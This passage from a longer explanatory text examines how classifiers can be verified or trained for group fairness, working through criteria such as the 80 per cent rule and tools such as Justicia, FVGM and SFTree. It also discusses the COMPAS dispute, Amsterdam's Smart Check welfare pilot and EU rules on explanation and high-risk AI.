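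However, a search limited to typical applicants could miss unfair treatment of the people whom the data represent worst. Calzavara and colleagues chose to cover all inputs partly because test sets often contain few members of minorities. Constraints that exclude only impossible inputs are safer than constraints that favor typical ones.

A proof of fairness for all inputs still holds if some of those inputs describe impossible people, because it also covers all the real ones. But including impossible people can make the percentage of unfair inputs too high or too low. The three-tree loan model takes ages from 0 to 100 as input, and its unfair region starts at 50. If only adults can apply, removing everyone under 18 raises the unfair share from 30 to 37 per cent.

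## Can a classifier be proved fair between groups?

A lender can treat similar applicants alike and still refuse a far larger share of one group than of another. Group fairness compares these refusal rates. The rules alone are not enough to prove group fairness, because the rates also depend on who applies. A proof therefore needs a probability distribution that describes the applicants, and its conclusion may not hold if that distribution is inaccurate.

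### Three ways to compare groups

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of every group. For two age groups, this means:

P(loan | under 25) = P(loan | 25 or over)

Exact equality is rare, so most tests allow some difference. The 80 per cent rule, from a US guideline on employment discrimination, requires the lowest approval rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest. Under this rule, a lender that approves 90 per cent of older applicants must approve at least 72 per cent of younger ones.

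Equalized odds also takes into account whether applicants would repay:

P(loan | under 25, would repay) = P(loan | 25 or over, would repay)

P(loan | under 25, would default) = P(loan | 25 or over, would default)

This allows different approval rates if the groups differ in the share of people who would default. It is harder to check, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

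In *Fairness Verification in Machine Learning*, Ghosh describes the verifier's task as checking whether f(M, D) ≥ δ, where M is the model, D is the distribution of applicants, f is the fairness measure and δ is the required level. For the 80 per cent rule, f is the lowest group approval rate divided by the highest, and δ is 0.8.

Suppose the lender has these figures about its applicants, and the features are independent of each other within each age group.

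| Share of applicants with | Under 25 | 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| income below 40 | 50% | 40% |
| income below 20 | 25% | 20% |
| debt above 5 | 30% | 30% |
| less than two years at the same address | 80% | 20% |

R2 refuses all younger applicants with an income below 40, who make up 50 per cent of the younger group. They include everyone under 25 whom R1 would refuse. Only R1 affects older applicants, and it refuses 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, of them. The approval rates are 50 per cent for younger applicants and 94 per cent for older ones, a ratio of 0.53, so the loan list fails the 80 per cent rule.

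### Editing age out of the rules

Shahrzad and colleagues argued that people can find and remove a biased condition far more easily in a rule set than in other models. The loan list looks like an ideal case, because only R2 mentions age. Suppose the lender replaces "age below 25" in R2 with "less than two years at the same address". The refusal rates become:

- under 25: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 41.5 per cent
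- 25 or over: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 12.8 per cent

The edited list passes the attribute-change test, since changing only an applicant's age no longer changes any decision. But a gap of 28.7 percentage points remains because the address condition is a proxy, which means it partly stands in for a sensitive attribute. The table compares this edit with two others.

| Version of R2 | Under 25 refused | 25 or over refused | Ratio of approval rates |
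|---|---|---|---|
| original | 50% | 6% | 0.53 |
| address instead of age | 41.5% | 12.8% | 0.67 |
| income below 40, at any age | 50% | 40% | 0.83 |
| deleted | 7.5% | 6% | 0.98 |

The third version passes the 80 per cent rule only by refusing more of the older applicants, and it gives no extra loans to younger ones. Deleting R2 almost closes the gap, but the list would then lend to the 22-year-old who defaulted in the earlier table of past borrowers.

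The claim about editing is therefore only partly right. Readable rules make it easy to find and remove a condition that names a sensitive attribute. But the rules don't show how many young people have moved recently, so a reader can't tell from the rules alone whether an edit has worked. Rerunning the evolutionary search without age could cause the same problem, because the fitness function would reward any feature that helps predict defaults, including proxies for age.

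A decision tree can pass the attribute-change test and still make different predictions for different groups. *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues) gives an example using data on five students and whether each enjoys a hike. A standard learner produced a tree that tests only gender. The paper's fair alternative predicts yes if it is sunny and there are no classes, so it ignores gender and passes the test. Yet both trees predict yes for the two students of one gender and no for the three of the other. With so few students, the link between gender and sunshine is presumably an accident, but the link between age and address would persist in a larger sample.

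Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the protected features may not capture everything discriminatory. They set aside statistical measures such as demographic parity because these "can hardly be studied from a formal angle". However, verifiers can check such measures, but only if they are given a description of the population.

### How much depends on the population

The address version fails the 80 per cent rule when 80 per cent of younger applicants have moved recently. It would pass if that share were 53 per cent or less and everything else stayed the same. A lender could therefore have a valid proof that the classifier passes in one town and still break the rule by using it in another.

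The figure of 41.5 per cent is also correct only if income and address are independent features. Suppose the lender knows only the separate percentages for each. If every younger applicant with an income below 40 has also moved recently, the edited list refuses 50 per cent of the group. If low incomes and recent moves overlap as little as possible, it could refuse as few as 30 per cent.

One precaution is to prove the property for a range of populations instead of a single one. For example, if the lender is confident that between 40 and 50 per cent of its younger applicants have moved recently, it only has to check the case where 50 per cent have, because the refusal rate rises with that share. Another precaution is to keep measuring fairness while the system is in use, which is the subject of *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025).

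### Justicia: calculating approval rates with a solver

*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2020) calculates approval rates using stochastic satisfiability. A stochastic SAT solver, unlike an ordinary one, takes a probability for each random variable and calculates how likely the formula is to be true.

The main example is a tree that decides who gets health insurance. The tree requires an income score of at least 0.29 if an applicant's fitness score is at least 0.61, and an income score of at least 0.69 otherwise. It never tests age, but fitness and income both vary with age in the invented population.

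| Probability | Everyone | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| fitness at least 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| income at least 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| income at least 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| approval | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The approval rate for everyone is 0.41 × 0.93 + 0.59 × 0.09, or 0.43. If the verifier uses these overall probabilities for both age groups, the rates are equal and the tree looks perfectly fair. With each group's own probabilities, the ratio is only 0.26. (Ghosh and colleagues give the lowest rate as 0.18.)

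The exact ratio is also 0.26, and Justicia reported 0.25. Two earlier verifiers reported 0.99. FairSquare uses an SMT solver, and VeriFair, from *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), uses sampling. A ratio of 0.99 is roughly right for a population in which fitness and income don't depend on age, so the error may lie in the description the tools received, not in their calculations. AI Fairness 360, a toolkit that measures the rates in a data sample, matched Justicia's figure, but Justicia's estimates varied 10 to 100 times less when the sample size changed.

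Justicia is also fast. On decision trees and linear classifiers from four real data sets, it took between 0.1 and 1 second. VeriFair took between 0.8 and 296 seconds, and FairSquare failed to finish five of the eight tests within 15 minutes.

Combining several sensitive attributes can produce many groups, such as one for each combination of race and sex. Justicia's slower mode calculates a rate for every group. In its fast mode, the solver instead searches for the groups with the highest and lowest rates. But the published algorithm for the fast mode uses the same feature probabilities for every group, so it can't detect proxies.

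Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate the fast mode on a variant of the insurance tree in which men with high fitness need no minimum income. It finds approval rates of 0.46 for men and 0.43 for women, a ratio of 0.93, which would pass the 80 per cent rule. But if we use the table's probabilities for each age group, and assume they are the same for both sexes, the tree approves 82 per cent of men under 40 and 19 per cent of women aged 40 or over. That ratio is 0.23, so a lender worried about proxies needs the slower mode.

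On census data, raising the number of groups from 5 to 40 lowered the ratio from about 0.9 to 0.3. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as extra discrimination against people who belong to two marginalized groups. They may be right, but part of the drop could be a statistical effect, because dividing groups more finely can never raise the ratio and estimates for small groups are unreliable.

They also used Justicia to test repairs to the training data. One repair, reweighing, gives some examples more influence to remove statistical bias. It raised the ratio between racial groups from 0.23 to 0.85 for a linear classifier that predicts income, but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.60 for a decision tree trained on the same data. Reweighing made the ratio worse for trees in three of the four reported comparisons, so a lender that repairs its data still has to check the finished tree.

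### FVGM: weighted sums and related features

A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Justicia has to translate this arithmetic into logic, which can make the formulas very large. Ghosh, Basu and Meel therefore developed FVGM, which works with the totals directly (*Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*, 2022).

In one of their examples, an applicant gets one point for belonging to group P and one each for features Q and R, loses one for feature S, and needs two points for approval. Q, R and S are independent, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. A member of P needs one more point. With Q, the applicant fails only if R is absent and S is present, so the chance of approval is 0.85. Without Q, the applicant needs R and must not have S, which has a chance of 0.35. The approval rate for members is:

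0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55

For everyone else it is 0.14. The method is efficient because the program only has to store how many points are still missing after each feature, so it can handle all combinations with the same total together.

FVGM handles related features with a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which features depend on which others and how strongly. If 60 per cent of P's members have Q but only 30 per cent of other people do, the approval rates become 0.65 and 0.11. Using the network makes the results more accurate, but the running time can double with each feature in it.

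FVGM solved all 100 test problems built from five real data sets. VeriFair solved more than 90, Justicia about 80 and FairSquare at most five. Ghosh and colleagues measured accuracy by generating artificial populations for which they could calculate the exact answer. With five features and one type of linear classifier, the true ratio averaged 0.089. FVGM's average estimate was 0.094, while the other tools' were at least 0.233. All these figures are far below the 0.8 limit, so the errors would not change the verdict here, but errors of that size could change it for a model near the limit.

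The FVGM paper also supplies more evidence against simple editing. Its classifier for the insurance problem approves an applicant if:

9.37 × income + 9.75 × fitness − 0.34 × (1 if aged 40 or over) ≥ 9.4

The classifier approves 86 per cent of people under 40 and 24 per cent of people aged 40 or over. The age term is easy to find and delete, but it is so small that deleting it would probably leave most of the gap.

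A better way to find proxies is to randomize one feature at a time and see how the approval rates change. Ghosh and colleagues call the change in a group's rate the feature's fairness influence. If half of each age group had moved recently, the edited loan list would refuse 28.75 per cent of younger applicants and 23 per cent of older ones, and the gap would shrink from 28.7 points to less than 6. The address condition is therefore the main source of the gap. *Interpretability and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Ghosh, 2023) describes a later tool, FairXplainer, which also measures the influence of combinations of features.

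FVGM might also work for rule sets that decide by a weighted vote, because such a vote is a weighted sum over the rules that match. The Bayesian network would have to describe how the matches depend on each other, which could be slow for a large set with many overlapping rules.

### SFTree: learning a tree under the 80 per cent rule

*Synthesizing Fair Decision Trees via Iterative Constraint Solving* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2022) includes the fairness requirement in the learning algorithm instead of checking a finished tree. Its algorithm, SFTree, differs from a greedy learner in that it searches all the subtrees that could follow a test, down to a limited depth, using an integer-programming solver to find the one with the best balance of accuracy, size and fairness. It keeps only the first test of that subtree, splits the data and repeats the process in each branch. If time remains, it runs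 again with a deeper search.

The solver can't divide one variable by another, so Wang and colleagues multiply out the 80 per cent rule. If the lender approves a of A younger applicants and b of B older ones, the requirement a/A ≥ 0.8 × b/B becomes:

a × B ≥ 0.8 × b × A

The table gives average results on three large data sets, with an ordinary greedy tree first and SFTree second. The sensitive attribute is sex in the loan default data and race in the other two.

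| Task | Accuracy (%) | Ratio of positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 81.5, 77.7 | 0.56, 0.84 |
| Loan default | 84.4, 81.2 | 0.64, 0.82 |
| Reoffending | 92.1, 87.2 | 0.64, 0.94 |

SFTree met the 80 per cent rule in all 14 tests. The greedy trees never did, and an earlier fairness-aware greedy method did so only twice. Each SFTree run took between 34 and 43 minutes, while the greedy methods took less than a minute. A solver that searched for the whole tree at once didn't finish within three hours.

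The accuracy figures are less impressive. On the income data, SFTree's tree is barely more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which would be right about 76 per cent of the time. The accuracy on the reoffending data is suspiciously high, since the models in Ranzato and colleagues' experiments were only 64 to 67 per cent accurate on that task. The data may have included features that reveal the outcome.

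Wang and colleagues call their trees "fair by construction", but the method as described applies its fairness rule separately to the data at each node, so a tree can be unfair even if each branch is fair. Suppose one branch receives 80 younger and 20 older applicants and approves a quarter of each group, while the other receives 20 younger and 80 older applicants and approves three quarters of each. The whole tree approves 35 of 100 younger applicants and 65 of 100 older ones, a ratio of 0.54. The better evidence that SFTree is fair is therefore its results on held-out data, though these do not prove that it will be fair to future applicants.

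*Fair and Optimal Decision Trees* (van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, 2022) instead applies demographic parity to the whole tree. This is difficult for exact learners that optimize the two branches independently, because a gap in one branch can cancel a gap in the other. The algorithm calculates the best and worst fairness each unfinished tree could reach, and discards trees that can't meet the limit. It is several orders of magnitude faster than earlier exact methods. It can also list the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, so the lender can see how much a stricter limit would reduce accuracy.

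### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose 70 per cent of younger applicants and 90 per cent of older ones would repay a loan. In both groups, a model approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default. It satisfies equalized odds exactly, but its approval rates differ:

- under 25: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69 per cent
- 25 or over: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83 per cent

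If a share r of a group would repay, and the model approves a share t of those who would repay and a share d of those who would default, its approval rate for the group is d + r × (t − d). If r differs between the groups but t and d do not, the approval rates are equal only if t = d, which means the model is no more likely to approve people who would repay than people who would default.

A third criterion, predictive parity, requires approved applicants from both groups to be equally likely to repay. The model fails this too, because 8.7 per cent of the younger people it approves would default, compared with 2.4 per cent of the older ones. A lender could satisfy all three criteria in this population only by refusing everyone.

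A model can sometimes satisfy looser versions of these criteria at the same time. This model satisfies equalized odds, and the ratio of its approval rates is 0.83, so it also passes the 80 per cent rule. If only 65 per cent of younger applicants would repay, the ratio would fall to 0.79, below the rule's threshold. The lender could still satisfy both criteria by approving 30 per cent of those who would default in each group, instead of 20 per cent. The ratio would then be 0.82, but more of the loans would go to people who default.

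## Do readable and tested models turn out fair in use?

A model that meets a chosen fairness criterion in testing may still treat people unfairly in use. In Florida, a list of three rules predicted reoffending about as well as a secret commercial score, but its accuracy did not make it fair. In Amsterdam, officials built a readable model to screen welfare applications, measured its bias and corrected for it. When they tried the model on new applicants, the bias had reversed.

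### A secret score for defendants

US judges and probation officers use COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, bases the scores on 137 questions and keeps the calculation secret. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation for the news organization ProPublica, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County with whether they reoffended over the next two years.

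Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that police later arrested 61 per cent of the people whom COMPAS had predicted would reoffend. The overall error rate was about the same for black and white defendants, but COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders at twice the rate of white defendants. It more often wrongly labelled white defendants as low-risk.

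Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing mainly that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants, which is a form of predictive parity. Both sides could be right, because this criterion conflicts with equal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

ProPublica's data also had an error. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had included non-reoffenders only if it could follow them for two years, but had kept reoffenders whom it could not follow for that long. This raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 per cent. It also inflated figures such as the 61 per cent, but it had little effect on the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS wrongly labelled high risk, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

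Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that secrecy made the dispute harder to resolve. They used public data to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula and found that the score does not seem to vary linearly with age, although Northpointe had said it did. ProPublica had assumed a linear relationship when it tested whether race affected the score after controlling for other factors. If the age effect is nonlinear, the score does not necessarily depend on race. This weakens ProPublica's claim about the formula, but not its counts of wrong predictions, which require no assumptions about how COMPAS works.

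Rudin and colleagues also suspect that officials often miscalculate COMPAS scores, which could add years to a prison sentence. If each of the 137 answers had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 75 per cent of defendants would have at least one wrong answer. Without the formula, they could not tell whether it had changed their score.

### Three rules instead of 137 questions

The rule list from the first section, which CORELS learned from ProPublica's data, predicts reoffending for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Angelino and colleagues found it about as accurate as COMPAS, so accuracy is a poor reason to use a secret model here. Defendants can check the prediction using their age, sex and number of prior offences. If each of these facts has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, only about 3 per cent of defendants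 would have an error to find.

The list also makes some odd decisions easy to see:

| Defendant | Prior offences | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| man aged 20 | 0 | reoffends |
| woman aged 20 | 3 | does not reoffend |
| woman aged 22 | 3 | reoffends |
| man aged 24 | 3 | does not reoffend |

It would be hard to justify to the first defendant why he is rated a higher risk than the second. The certificate of optimality does not justify the rating, because it covers only the model's training error and length, and the training data contain too many reoffenders.

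Race does not appear in the list, but a reader can't tell from the rules how often the list wrongly labels black and white defendants. The number of prior offences on record depends partly on where the police look. Suppose two people each commit six offences, one in a neighbourhood where the police record 80 per cent of offences and the other in a neighbourhood where they record 40 per cent. The first person has a 90 per cent chance of having more than three offences on record, and the second has an 18 per cent chance. An accuracy test might not expose the problem, because the data count people as reoffenders only if the police catch them again. The first person is more likely to be caught, so the harsher prediction would look correct.

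### Smart Check: a readable model for welfare applications

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can request bank records and visit people's homes, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the MIT Technology Review story *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of faulty applications.

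Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, or EBM. Like the boosted trees in earlier sections, an EBM adds up the outputs of many small trees, but most of its trees test only one feature each. The trees for each feature therefore combine into one curve or table showing how many points each value adds to or subtracts from the total. Some EBMs also have tables for pairs of features. Smart Check converted the total into a risk score between 0 and 1 and flagged applicants who scored above 0.56.

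For example, suppose everyone starts at −0.5, and an applicant gets 0.3 for an earlier benefit claim, 0.4 for assets and 0.2 for having several addresses. The total is 0.4 and the risk score is 0.60, so the model flags the application. Without the points for addresses, the score would be 0.55 and the model would not flag it. Removing the points for either of the other two features would also prevent the flag. Every feature in an EBM contributes to every decision, whereas only the matching rules count in a rule set. An applicant can therefore see each contribution but may find no single condition that caused the result.

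Interpretable models can be nearly as accurate as opaque ones. In *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, Räz (2025) found that explainable boosting machines predicted long-term unemployment in Switzerland almost as well as the best black-box models.

Smart Check used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. It removed some features after criticism from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still wanted the city to stop the project, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through an algorithm was disproportionate.

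### Four measures of the same bias

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Share | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| of all applicants, flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| of flagged applicants, wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| of all applicants, wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| of applicants who needed no investigation, flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

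The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, since calculating it requires checking only the applications the model flags.

But the city's measure of fairness can hide a difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation. The figures imply that about 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants and about 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants needed none. If the model wrongly flagged 14 of every 100 applicants in each group, the city would count it as fair. But an applicant who needed no investigation would face a 26 per cent risk of one if Dutch and a 35 per cent risk if not.

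The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which organizations rarely do before they introduce such a system. Caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

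To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 needed investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as about 0.83 gives both groups a weighted total of 50 who needed investigation. The other 60 Western applicants count as about 0.83 each and the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, so each group still adds up to 100. Nationality no longer predicts the outcome in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to rely on features that stand in for nationality.

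On the old applications, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags. In the city's tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the city had not tested for bias against full-time parents. The original model already wrongly flagged them more often than other people, and the new one put them at a greater disadvantage.

A model usually can't satisfy all fairness criteria exactly, but improving on one doesn't always make another worse. Wrongly flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants, for instance, would also have narrowed the gap in the overall share flagged. Lighthouse Reports' claim that such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed is therefore too strong.

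### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. The table shows which group was wrongly flagged more often at each stage.

| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| caseworkers | Dutch | women |
| original model | non-Dutch, by 30% | men, by 14% |
| reweighted model, old applications | about equal | men |
| reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | women, by 22% |

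Lighthouse Reports also found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and that the share of investigations that were justified barely changed. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' numbers deserve more weight because they published their data and code. But privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. It also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Neither side could compare the two methods on the same applications, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot.

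One likely reason for the extra investigations is that the training data did not resemble real applicants. Over half of the 3,400 past cases used for training were labelled as needing investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. This difference matters even for a model that always flags 70 per cent of the applications that need investigation and 30 per cent of those that don't. If half of all applications need investigation, 30 per cent of its flags are wrong, but if only 7 per cent do, 85 per cent are wrong. Lighthouse Reports thinks that a higher threshold would have prevented the excess flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

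Chance may explain part of the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22 per cent. If the model had no bias, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in six. If wrong flags were twice as common, the same percentage gap or a larger one would occur about one time in 30. A pilot of this size could therefore leave real doubt about whether the model was biased, so the city's word "inconclusive" is reasonable. Small differences between groups in the earlier tests were likewise weak evidence that the model was fair.

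The labels were another weakness because they came from past investigations and, as the city admitted, were partly subjective. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect one group, reweighting the records by nationality could balance the totals without showing which labels were wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also warned that balancing one attribute would not ensure fairness for groups defined by more than one, such as women with a migration background.

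Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. The city then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased.

The city last updated *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register, in September 2025. The entry lists the model as out of use but still contains the claims from before the pilot that it is better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

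In 2024, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council, announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. This could produce better evidence, because random checks show how common errors are in each group, regardless of whom a caseworker or a model already suspects.

### The right to an explanation

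The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what people can demand when an automated system makes a decision about them. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

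The court ruled that EU data protection law gives her a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a contrastive explanation. For example, the lender could tell the 22-year-old with an income of 30 and no debt that an income of 40 would have led to a loan. Sending an applicant the 1,923 rules of an XCSF model would not meet the requirement, even though each rule is readable.

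The word "actually" matters for distillation. If a neural network makes the decision, an explanation taken from a tree that imitates it would probably be inadequate whenever the two differ.

Companies can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, and the court ruled that this was incompatible with EU law. If a company says the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Access to other people's data could matter for fairness, because an explanation of one decision can't reveal a difference between groups. A woman might learn that Smart Check flagged her because of her registered addresses, but not that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men.

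The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Amsterdam maintained that Smart Check only gave advice, since employees reviewed every flag and made the final decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court had ruled that a score can count as an automated decision if the company using it relies on it heavily. Having an employee sign off on the result is therefore not always enough to avoid the duty.

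### Learned and hand-written rules under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats rules differently depending on where they came from. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, including those built with machine learning, and its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Act would probably apply to the two-rule loan list if an evolutionary algorithm produced it from past loans, but not if a bank employee wrote it, even though every applicant would get the same decision. This distinction has some logic, because an employee can be asked why the income threshold is 40. But hand-written rules can be just as unfair, and they remain subject to data protection and discrimination law.

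The Act classes credit scoring and decisions about public benefits as high-risk uses. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for possible bias, among other duties. People affected by certain decisions based on such a system can ask what role it played, even if a person made the final decision. This right would close much of the gap left by Amsterdam's argument about human review.

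Most duties for these uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.
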